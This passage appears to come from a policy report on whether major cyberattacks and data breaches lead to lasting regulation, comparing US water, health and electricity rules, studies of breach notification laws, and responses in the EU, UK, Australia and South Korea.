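The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water, but the states carry out most inspections. On 3 March 2023 EPA sent the states a memo telling them to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. EPA did not ask for public comment on this new requirement, saying it was only interpreting an existing rule about equipment and operations.

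Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued over the EPA memo in April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without following the required procedure, and that small towns would have to pay for it. A federal appeals court suspended the memo in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Operators switched to manual control and the water kept flowing. Many utilities had connected controllers of this type to the internet without changing the factory password, a mistake that a simple inspection checklist might have caught. The attack did not revive the requirement, and federal officials instead wrote to state governors asking for help.

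The states had a strong case on procedure. The FCC later took a similar shortcut with its ruling on telephone networks. In both cases, officials avoided the ordinary process because it was slow, and they ended up with no requirement in place.

A statute in force since 2018 still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. It doesn't require particular defences. EPA said in May 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating some of the statute's basic requirements.

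Attacks have since brought the subject back before Congress. Water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents in the summer of 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*. The hackers targeted operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping, according to Starks (2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). One bill would give EPA direct authority over water systems' cybersecurity. A rival bill, H.R. 2594, would let an industry-led body write the standards. The same kind of split helped defeat the data breach bills of 2015.

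### Health care after Change Healthcare

In February 2024 a ransomware gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that handles about 15 billion transactions a year. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many doctors and hospitals went weeks without payment. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and lent billions of dollars to medical practices and hospitals. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen login details on a remote-access system that lacked multifactor authentication. The old account used to breach Colonial Pipeline also lacked it.

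Health companies were already subject to a 2003 federal security rule. But many of its safeguards are "addressable", meaning that an organisation can adopt an alternative if it considers the standard measure unreasonable in its circumstances. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to end most of that discretion and require health companies to encrypt data, use a second login check, and be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours. It estimated the first-year cost at $9 billion.

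Hospital groups asked Trump to withdraw the proposed rule, saying that hospitals with thin margins could not afford it. They had some reason to feel aggrieved, because the failure occurred at Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of one of the country's richest insurers. But the rule would also cover Change Healthcare, and its requirement for multi-factor authentication addresses the cause of the breach.

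The department kept the proposal on its agenda and aimed to issue the final version in May 2026. It had planned to allow about eight months between publication and compliance, so even if it met that target, hospitals would not have to comply until 2027. No federal security requirement prompted by the Change Healthcare breach has yet taken effect.

New York again acted sooner, adopting security rules in October 2024 that require hospitals to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. As with its rules for banks, the state had begun work on these before the breach.

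### Why the industries differ

| Response | Legal form | Took effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline incident reports | Emergency directive | May 2021 | A lasting rule, dependent on renewal |
| Pipeline security measures | Emergency directive | July 2021 | Apparently a lasting rule, dependent on renewal |
| Permanent pipeline and rail rule | Agency rule | Not in effect | Proposed in November 2024 |
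| Coast Guard rule for ports and ships | Agency rule | July 2025 | Provisional until July 2030 |
| CIRCIA reports | Statute and agency rule | Not in effect | Final rule pending at the White House in November |
| Cybersecurity in water inspections | Agency memo | March 2023 | Withdrawn in October 2023 |
| Stronger health security rule | Agency rule | Not in effect | Proposed in January 2025 |

*An Improvised Patchwork*, a 2021 study by Sean Atkins and Chappell Lawson, compared cybersecurity policy across essential industries. The title fits these results, but the differences partly reflect each agency's legal powers. TSA already had emergency powers over pipelines, while EPA depended on the states and CISA could not require private companies to report. The number of organisations also matters. TSA can deal individually with about a hundred pipeline operators, but the country has roughly 50,000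 community water systems, many of which serve small towns with little money.

Visible harm explains the pattern less well than Birkland's theory suggests. The attack on Change Healthcare disrupted medical care across the country for weeks, but the rule proposed afterward has not taken effect. Colonial's shutdown lasted less than a week and led to binding duties within a month.

Electricity has the most durable regulatory system, and it grew out of a blackout that was not caused by a cyberattack. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability council had wanted mandatory standards since the late 1990s, but the legislation kept stalling in Congress. Congress passed it in 2005 as part of a large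 energy law, which defined reliability to include protection against cyberattacks.

Under that law, an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Violations initially carried fines of up to $1 million a day. FERC approved the first full set of cybersecurity standards in January 2008, and electricity companies have had to follow successive versions since.

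Electricity companies had unusual reasons to accept this. The grid connects them, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbours. Each company therefore gains when the others have to meet a standard. Many can also recover the cost of compliance through the prices regulators let them charge. A failure at a small water system mostly harms its own customers, and its managers may have to ask the town council for money to comply. These differences are a reason to doubt that the industry-led model in H.R. 2594 would work as well for water.

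The arrangement could also allow regulatory capture, since the industry drafts its own rules. FERC can reject a standard or order a new one, but it can't write one itself. The standards generally don't cover the local lines that deliver power to homes.

In return, officials do not need a new law after each incident. In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at an electrical substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC ordered a physical security standard and gave the industry 90 days to write it. FERC approved the standard that November. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*, FERC approved an expanded version on 10 September 2026, with a compliance deadline of October 2028.

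## Statistical studies and surveys: public concern, bills passed, and whether the laws worked

Case histories cannot fully separate the effect of a breach from everything else happening at the time. Researchers have tried to do so by randomly assigning some people to see news of attacks and by comparing many companies or states over time. They have studied public opinion and the effects of notification laws in some detail, but have done very little research on how legislators decide whether to act.

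### Public concern after an attack

News of a cyberattack seems to make people want more regulation, at least in the short term. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) showed 1,022 Israelis staged television reports of attacks on national infrastructure, choosing at random who saw deadly attacks and who saw non-lethal ones. The reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity rules. People who saw a deadly attack tended to favour rules that make the government warn citizens, while those who saw a non-lethal one leaned towards oversight policies.

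The broadcasts were fictional, and a survey can't easily recreate the shock of a real attack. Israelis may also be quicker than Americans to see an attack as a matter of national security. The researchers studied support for policies that limit citizens' own privacy, which is not the same as support for making a company patch its servers.

In *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022), Shandler and two co-authors report that even minor attacks changed political attitudes in several countries and among supporters of different parties. They found that the public considered cyber operations more threatening than COVID-19 or North Korean nuclear weapons. But they stress that voters lose faith in institutions. Fear could therefore reduce support for regulation as well as increase it, since people who distrust the government may not want it to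 write more rules.

Data theft probably moves people less than attacks on infrastructure. For *The Microfoundations of State Cybersecurity*, Kostyuk and Wayne (2021) ran a US survey experiment on different types of data breach. Participants started with very little concern about cybersecurity and knew little about how to protect themselves. A personally relevant breach made them see more risk and say they would be more careful, but it had much less effect on what they did online. People who don't change their online habits after a breach also seem unlikely to write to Congress about it.

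Opinion polls give a different impression. A poll by the Pearson Institute and AP-NORC found that most Americans were worried about cyberattacks, and about as worried for their personal information as for energy or defence systems. Telling a pollster that you are worried takes little effort, which may explain much of the difference. The poll also found that Americans saw the Chinese and Russian governments as the largest threats, so they may readily believe a company that blames foreign spies for a breach.

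The best evidence on how long concern lasts comes from studies of attention after real breaches, because an experiment or a single poll cannot show this. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, used Google searches and online news mentions to measure public attention to each company, and found that scrutiny of most breaches was fairly low. With more than 10,000 breaches announced by American organisations in about 15 years, few could have held the public's attention for long.

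Bana and colleagues then matched the breaches with online job advertisements. Companies were two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs after a breach, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. They were also about two points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. Companies that attracted a lot of attention shifted their hiring towards security. This suggests that public pressure can improve security without a new law, although companies may not have filled the jobs they advertised. The breaches that attract the most attention also tend to be the worst, so those companies might have sought more security staff even without the attention.

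Customers and investors seem to lose interest quickly. Bana and colleagues cite a review which found that a typical breach lowered a listed company's share value by about 0.3 per cent, and only briefly. They also cite a study which found that users of a breached matchmaking site reduced their activity and deleted photographs for only a short time. Another study found that listed companies choose busy news days to announce breaches, which reduces attention further.

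These findings fit Downs's account of public interest fading, but they are about investors and customers rather than voters. None of these researchers followed the same people's views on regulation through the months after a real breach, so the length of the policy window is still a guess.

### From breaches to laws

Members of Congress introduce far more breach bills than Congress passes. After the ChoicePoint breach, none of almost 20 notification bills in Congress became a general law, while 22 of the 35 states that considered data security bills in 2005 passed them. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the federal figure counts bills and the state figure counts legislatures, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain.

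Most bills on any subject fail, so a low success rate does not show that breaches have no effect on Congress. A better test would compare how similar cybersecurity bills fare just after a large breach and in quieter periods. Nobody appears to have published such a test across many breaches. Cybersecurity does not even have an equivalent of Romano's small study of banking laws.

The nearest attempt is an undergraduate thesis, *An Analysis of the Relationship Between Recent Electronic Data Breaches* (Wilson, 2020). Wilson compared press reports of breaches in health care, finance, government and education from 2010 to 2019 with the number of data security and privacy laws that states passed each year. Breach reports peaked in 2011, when states passed only five such laws. Over the decade, reports mostly declined while the number of new laws rose.

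Wilson suggests that the laws may have reduced the number of breaches, but he compares only ten yearly totals, without a statistical test, and other explanations are possible. For example, legislators may take years to respond to a year with many breaches, or journalists may have stopped reporting breaches that no longer seemed new. Wilson attributes a jump in new laws in 2018 to interference in the 2016 election, but the Equifax breach, which became public in September 2017, seems at least as likely a cause.

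Wilson also cites a 2015 analysis that found more data protection policies followed years with many breaches of government systems. This is also a correlation, but it fits the case histories, in which duties on federal agencies survived better than those on software suppliers and telephone carriers.

One problem for any proper study is that states did not adopt their laws independently. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and by its dates 24 of the 51 laws took effect in 2005 or 2006. Counting these as 24 separate responses to breaches would be misleading, because states were reacting to the same few scandals and copying the same text.

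The other problem is that notification laws reveal breaches, as California's law did with the ChoicePoint breach. States with these laws will therefore tend to have more known breaches, even if breaches played no part in passing the laws.

### Whether notification laws reduced harm

A notification law could reduce harm by letting people freeze their credit or close an account before a thief uses their data. It may also lead companies to improve their security to avoid having to send notification letters. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested whether the laws reduce harm by counting identity thefts, using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. They warn against counting breaches instead, because the laws increase the number that companies report.

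States adopted their laws in different years, which economists call staggered adoption, so researchers can compare states that have just adopted a law with states that have not. If identity theft rises by 10 per cent in the first group and by 16 per cent in the second over the same period, researchers attribute the six-point difference to the law. This assumes that theft would have risen equally in both groups without the law. Researchers can check whether theft followed similar trends in both groups in earlier years, but they can never prove the assumption.

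The comparison gets harder once most states have a law, because a simple version of the method then compares late adopters with early ones. If the early adopters are still improving, the late adopters will look worse, and a law that works can appear to have no effect.

Romanosky and colleagues grouped complaints from 2002 to 2009 into 800 observations, one for each state and half-year, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 per cent, or 6.1 per cent in the published version. An earlier version, using data up to 2006, had found no significant effect. In an account that the blogger Dissent (2010) reposted in *Recommended*, Romanosky said that the longer period gave companies and consumers more time to adapt. That is plausible, but the effect appeared only after more years were added, so it needs confirmation from later data.

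The complaint data also have weaknesses. Many victims never complain, and the data do not show how the thief got the information. Estimates of the share of identity theft that begins with a company's records range from 12 to 35 per cent. If the laws cut all identity theft by 6 per cent, they must have prevented at least a sixth of the thefts that began with companies, which seems a large effect for a notification letter. Romanosky and colleagues also quote the law professor Fred Cate, who argued that a letter is too little if breaches really hurt people and a waste of money if they don't.

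Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested whether California's 2002 disclosure law changed what companies do. Websites usually announce which version of server software they run, and the Internet Archive has stored these announcements for years. Murciano-Goroff used them to track 213,810 companies, comparing those headquartered in California with those elsewhere, before and after the law passed. Companies that ran older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so the age of a company's software is a reasonable measure of its care over security.

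Software at the Californian companies became 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been. That was about ten days on average, and about a month among the 1,000 most popular websites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The comparison probably understates it, because the law also covered companies in the comparison group that held Californians' data. The study also measured only server software, which is one part of security.

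Vaaler and Greenwood reached the most negative conclusion. They used a public list of breaches to compare the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 (765 observations), and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records lost. The result was the same for breaches caused by hacking and by employees' mistakes, and for laws that let victims sue.

The study describes this as a precise finding of no effect, but its own figures do not support that. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 21 per cent for the number of breaches, and from a fall of about 70 per cent to more than a fourfold increase for records lost. The test for records would have treated even a fall of four-fifths as too small to matter. The study makes it unlikely that the laws halved the number of breaches, but it can't rule out a smaller improvement.

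Staggered adoption is a problem here too. About 85 per cent of the weight in Vaaler and Greenwood's main estimate for records came from comparisons with states that already had a law. The other 15 per cent came from comparing early adopters with states that had not yet acted, and those comparisons suggested a large fall in records lost. Vaaler and Greenwood checked their result with a newer method designed for this problem and found no clear fall. The check is a fair response, but so few states lacked a law after 2009 that any method would have little data for comparison.

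Some of those states may also be in the wrong group. Vaaler and Greenwood date Connecticut's law to 2012 and Florida's to 2014, but Romanosky and colleagues had already described the penalties under both states' laws. So at least two of the eight states that Vaaler and Greenwood treat as having no law in 2010 seem to have had one. Misclassifying states this way makes it harder to detect any effect.

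Vaaler and Greenwood first reproduced the earlier result on identity theft. From 2005 to 2010, the laws reduced reports by about 5 per cent. Over the full 15 years the estimate fell to about 3 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They concluded that the benefit had not lasted, and pointed to changes in the 2010s such as the growth of online markets for stolen identities. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent, so a lasting reduction of 6 per cent is possible.

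Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested one reason the laws might work, which is that companies should take more care if customers abandon those that lose data. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement shops. The thieves took 56 million numbers, using a supplier's login and a variant of the software that other thieves had used against Target a year earlier. The publicity about Target had evidently not been enough to protect Home Depot.

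Hydari and colleagues obtained debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. Angry customers should have left the stores near a Lowe's more readily. The researchers found no evidence that they did, and concluded that the laws may be ineffective.

This is a clever design, but it covers one breach of one company. The margin of error on sales is about 18 per cent either way, though it is much smaller for the number of visits. If customers everywhere spent less, the comparison would not show it. A company may also fear lawsuits and regulators more than lost sales. A journalist broke the news, so the study tests the effect of bad publicity, not of a letter required by state law. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer whose customers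 did spend less through the breached sales channel, although they moved to its other channels and the effect wore off.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Years | What it measured | Whose location it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Identity theft reports | The victim's | About 6 per cent lower |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | Identity theft reports | The victim's | About 3 per cent lower, not distinguishable from zero |
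| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | Number of breaches | Mostly the company's | About 4 per cent lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Murciano-Goroff | Around 2002 | Age of server software | The company's | 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer |
| Hydari and colleagues | 2014 | Sales after a breach | The store's | No detectable fall |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers used the location of the victims or of the companies. A notification law protects the residents of the state that passed it, wherever the company is. Victims report identity theft from the state where they live, so a study of these reports compares people who had the law's protection with people who did not. A study that sorts companies by location can't make this comparison. A Texan retailer with Californian customers had to comply with California's law from 2003, so comparing it with a Californian retailer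 will understate the law's effect.

For the same reason, a late law probably changed little. By 2006 most large companies already had to send letters because they had customers in several states with laws. When Alabama and South Dakota passed their laws in 2018, those companies had little left to change. The late laws could have had almost no effect even if the first few had a considerable one.

The details of each law may matter too, and averaging over 51 different laws hides differences in their effects. Murciano-Goroff cites research finding that hospitals encrypted more data where state law excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted records. Other research cited there found that laws capping penalties reduced identity theft more, perhaps because companies were more willing to admit a breach. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, one study found that medical identity theft fell in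 California after the state revised its law in 2016, while another found that effects across the country ranged from helpful to harmful.

Many companies may not comply. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a study of breaches from 2005 to 2012, which found that the laws led to more notifications but that the overall notification rate remained extremely low. Other companies may never look for intruders, as the mutual fund industry had warned.

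The laws probably reduced identity theft by a few per cent in the 2000s and made companies slightly more careful. There is no good evidence that they reduced the number of breaches, but the data are too poor to rule out a moderate reduction. Much of that data exists because of the laws. For example, the list that Vaaler and Greenwood used draws partly on breaches that state governments make public.

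Notification laws have probably lasted partly because they require little of companies. A law that leads the average company to update its server software ten days sooner gives industry little reason to seek repeal. Hospital groups fought the far more expensive health security rule while it was still a proposal.

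## Comparisons: other countries and other industries

All nine breaches in the record are American, so the weak follow-through could come from breaches themselves or from how the United States makes law. Breaches everywhere tend to do scattered harm that soon drops out of the news. In the United States, most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, each state has its own laws, and agencies change direction with each president. Comparisons with other countries and other American industries can help separate these explanations.

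### The European Union: law on a schedule

The European Union's main cybersecurity laws did not begin with a breach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws and plans them years ahead. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. A regulation binds companies directly, while a directive requires each country to write its requirements into national law by a set date.

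| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network-security directive (NIS) | February 2013 | July 2016 | May 2018 |
| Second network-security directive (NIS2) | December 2020 | December 2022 | October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation | September 2022 | October 2024 | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest |

The NIS directive required operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, to secure their networks and report serious incidents. The EU adopted it ten months before WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England in May 2017, so governments only had to apply an existing law when the attack came.

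The dates of NIS2 rule out an attack as its origin even more clearly. The Commission published its proposal three days after the SolarWinds attack became public on 13 December 2020, which was too little time to draft a directive. The first directive had required the Commission to review that law by May 2021, and the Commission had consulted the public on changes from July to October 2020. NIS2 in turn requires a review by October 2027 and every three years after that.

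Attacks may still have affected the negotiations over NIS2. Parliament and the Council were working on it during the Colonial Pipeline attack, the shutdown of Ireland's health service and the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they reached a deal in May 2022. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, is more closely linked to particular attacks, since the Commission cited WannaCry and Kaseya when it proposed the law. But national governments had already called for rules on connected devices in December 2020, seven months before the Kaseya attack.

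The contrast with the United States is sharpest in the regulation of telephone networks. Since 2011 EU law has required carriers to manage the security of their networks and report serious breaches to a national regulator. The requirement grew out of a review of telecoms law that began in 2006, before any famous attack on a European carrier, and it has remained through two rewrites of the law. The FCC imposed a comparable duty on American carriers after Salt Typhoon and withdrew it ten months later.

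The EU is also slow, however. The first directive took five years and three months to go from proposal to application, and the Cyber Resilience Act will take just as long. If CISA's rule takes effect in early 2027, CIRCIA will have taken about five and a half years from the first bill. The EU's advantage is that legislators write the starting date into the law, so a slow agency cannot postpone it indefinitely, but slow national parliaments can still cause delay. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member countries for failing to put NIS2 fully into national law by the October deadline, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

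Since late 2025 the EU has also been moving to loosen its rules. Since May 2018, its data protection regulation has given companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high. It also proposed a single portal for reports that companies now file separately under several laws. In January 2026 it proposed easing compliance with NIS2 for about 28,700 companies, although the same package would let the EU force risky foreign suppliers out of telephone networks. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the data and reporting changes. They still had to negotiate a final text with the Parliament.

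According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry thinks this drive is too slow and digital-rights groups think it goes too far. The proposals resemble the trimming that Coffee expects after a crisis, except that no crisis produced these laws, and the proposals come from a general campaign to cut costs for European business. They would keep the core duties, including the duty to report a serious breach. A single portal would address the same complaint about duplicate reports that has slowed CIRCIA.

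### The United Kingdom: a bill in its third year

Britain had already put the first directive into its law when it left the EU. In January 2022 the Conservative government proposed extending the rules to managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. That November it promised to legislate when Parliament had time, but it never introduced a bill.

On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which processes blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one hospital later concluded that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Labour won an election a month after the attack and announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill within two weeks of winning. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that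 Ian Murray, the minister who opened the first main debate on the bill in January 2026, began with the attack.

Ministers introduced the bill only in November 2025. Two months later Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, said the bill was expected to become law in mid-2026, but it had not done so by early December. In October the House of Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The Commons took up the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and MPs rejected a Conservative change to one of them by 278 to 93 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). The Lords were due to consider the result on 7 December.

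The bill would extend the rules to managed service providers and data centres. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, then warn the customers likely to have been harmed. They would also have to report some intrusions that had not yet disrupted anything, which the existing rules largely miss.

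None of this will bind anyone on the day the bill becomes law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that the government must first consult industry and then write secondary legislation. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff, estimates that the main duties will not apply until about 2028. If this single estimate is right, the rules will reach hospitals' suppliers about four years after the Synnovis attack, which ministers used to justify them.

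The bill as introduced also doesn't cover retailers or carmakers, the targets of the British attacks that did the most economic damage. In 2025 hackers cost Marks & Spencer about £300 million in profit and stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Lords committee whose report Martin describes called the bill's scope limited, and other critics note that it leaves out most of the public sector. Ministers have been more willing to add new powers than to widen the scope. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that they were considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. In October they proposed an amendment on security incidents that involve AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

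Britain lacks most of the usual American obstacles to legislation, but its reform has still taken almost as long as CIRCIA. The government has had a large majority in the Commons since July 2024, a minority cannot block a bill by talking, no state laws stand in the way, and both main parties favoured extending the rules when in government. Martin counts more than five years since work on the reform began. Evidently, a technical bill that voters do not ask about can be delayed even without the American obstacles.

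### Australia: higher penalties in ten weeks

Australia's government responded quickly to two large data thefts in 2022. On 22 September Optus, the second-largest telephone company, disclosed that a hacker had taken data on up to 9.8 million customers, including many passport and driving licence numbers. In October criminals stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a health insurer. Medibank refused to pay a ransom, and the criminals published patients' records, including some about abortions and addiction treatment. Australia has about 26 million people, so each theft may have affected more than a third of the population.

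Australia's Parliament raised the penalties for serious or repeated breaches of privacy law on 28 November, 67 days after Optus announced its breach. The maximum for a company rose from A$2.22 million to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained from the violation or, if a court cannot calculate that benefit, 30 per cent of the company's turnover in the relevant period. The new maximum took effect on 13 December.

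Australia's previous government had already promised in 2019 to raise the maximum penalty to A$10 million or 10 per cent of turnover, and had published a draft bill in October 2021. Labor won power in May 2022, and after the Optus breach four months later it made the stalled proposal much tougher. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The Optus breach is also closely comparable to the Equifax breach, which exposed data on a similar share of the American population. Warren and Warner's bill offered the same kind of remedy after Equifax, but it failed.

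Australia's higher maximum penalty has had less effect so far than the speed of its adoption suggests, because it does not apply to earlier conduct. The privacy regulator sued Medibank in June 2024 and Optus in August 2025 under the old limits. In October 2025 a court imposed the first civil penalty under Australia's Privacy Act, A$5.8 million, on the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs for a breach in February 2022.

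The broader response took two years. Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act in November 2024. The Act requires operators of critical infrastructure, and businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. That duty took effect in May 2025, while the equivalent American duty under CIRCIA cannot take effect until a rule is final. The Act also requires minimum security standards for smart devices and creates a Cyber Incident Review Board, much like the American board whose members DHS dismissed. The Australian board is more secure because abolishing it would require another Act. It can also demand documents from companies.

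Nobody can yet say whether these laws will last. The higher penalties reach their fifth anniversary in December 2027 and the ransom reporting requirement in May 2030. A change of governing party ended the software attestations and the FCC's ruling in the United States, but these laws have not faced one because Labor won again in 2025.

### South Korea: a tougher fine after two breaches

South Korea had two very large breaches in 2025. SK Telecom, the biggest mobile carrier, lost data on 23.24 million users that spring. In November Coupang, the biggest online retailer, reported a data theft that investigators traced to a former employee. The regulator later put the number affected at about 37.5 million, in a country of 52 million.

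Legislators responded to the Coupang breach within weeks. On 15 December a National Assembly subcommittee approved a bill to raise the maximum fine for a major leak of personal data from 3 to 10 per cent of a company's revenue. The full committee approved it two days later with support from both main parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 10% of Total Revenue in Fines for Personal Data Leaks*. The Assembly passed it on 12 February 2026. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* attributes the law to public demand after a run of breaches at telephone companies, banks and online platforms.

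The law took effect on 11 September, and its terms are milder than the headline figure suggests. According to Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026), the higher maximum applies in three situations: repeated violations within three years, a leak affecting more than 10 million people, or a leak that follows from ignoring a regulator's order. The first two also require intent or gross negligence. The regulator excludes revenue unrelated to the violation and can cut the fine by up to 40 per cent if the company had already invested in protecting data. It will also run a "guidance period" until the end of 2027, so enforcement may be gentle at first.

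The discount gives companies a reason to spend money before a breach, which American notification laws do only indirectly. The law also requires a company to warn people within 72 hours if it has good reason to suspect a leak, even if it can't yet confirm whose data the intruders took. A second law, in force since October, adds duties for companies' chief security officers and new fines, according to the law firm Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act* (2026).

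The old law already allowed heavy fines. In June 2026 the regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won, about $409 million, under its 3 per cent limit. The fine was close to the company's operating profit for the previous year (Lee, 2026, *Coupang hit with record $409 mil. fine over massive data breach*). About a third of it was for violations other than the breach, including collecting records of people's online activity without permission (IANS, 2026, *Coupang fined record $410 million over huge data breach, unauthorised data collection*). By contrast, the FTC could not fine Equifax.

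Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak* reported that Coupang quickly signalled it would go to court. Its parent company is American, and Claims Journal's *Korea Fines Coupang Record $409 Million for Data Breach* (2026) describes the affair as a diplomatic dispute. Within a day of the fine, the Korea Times was covering an argument over whether it was proportionate and would deter investors. In August the Assembly amended the same privacy law again to let organisations use personal information to develop AI in the public interest, with the regulator's approval and added safeguards, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The higher fines cannot pass the five-year test before September 2031.

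### Nuclear power and accounting

The United States has sometimes adopted lasting rules after disasters in other industries, so the political system is unlikely to be the only reason when cybersecurity breaches fail to produce them.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed every plant, rewrote its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. The emergency planning rules took effect in November 1980 and have bound plants ever since. The industry moved faster and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. The Institute sends teams of engineers to inspect each plant and shows the results to the heads of the other companies.

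The Institute is not a government body and its standards are not law, so it does not meet the test for a lasting rule, although it has outlived many laws. Its members had an unusually good reason to police one another, because a second meltdown at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them. Electricity companies accepted mandatory standards partly for a similar reason. A retailer that loses its customers' card numbers does not threaten its rivals in this way.

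The Chernobyl accident led to two international treaties within five months. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted both treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation may cross borders, and the other provides for emergency help.

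The speed owed a lot to the IAEA's preparation. It had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which its staff could turn into treaties. The two treaties also required little of governments before an accident because, like breach notification laws, they apply only once the harm has begun. Governments did not agree on a treaty about the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and that one relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

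After the March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, IAEA members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 nuclear safety treaty to require countries to build safer reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration instead. Japan did much more, replacing its nuclear regulator in 2012 and imposing stricter standards in 2013, so a count of treaties alone would badly understate the response.

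In accounting, it took two scandals to produce a strong law. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. By the following spring the House had passed a mild bill, and a stronger one was in a Senate committee. On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the stronger bill 97–0 three weeks later, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. It created a regulator for audit firms and made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. In 2025 the House voted to fold that regulator into the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the plan.

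### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, used several of these cases to ask whether an AI disaster would lead to a treaty. Its authors compared Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with the hole in the ozone layer and with COVID-19 and earlier epidemics, and drew out five conditions that seem to make an international agreement more likely:

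1. An established body already has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' interests are aligned closely enough to overcome their rivalries.
5. A technical or legal remedy is ready to use.

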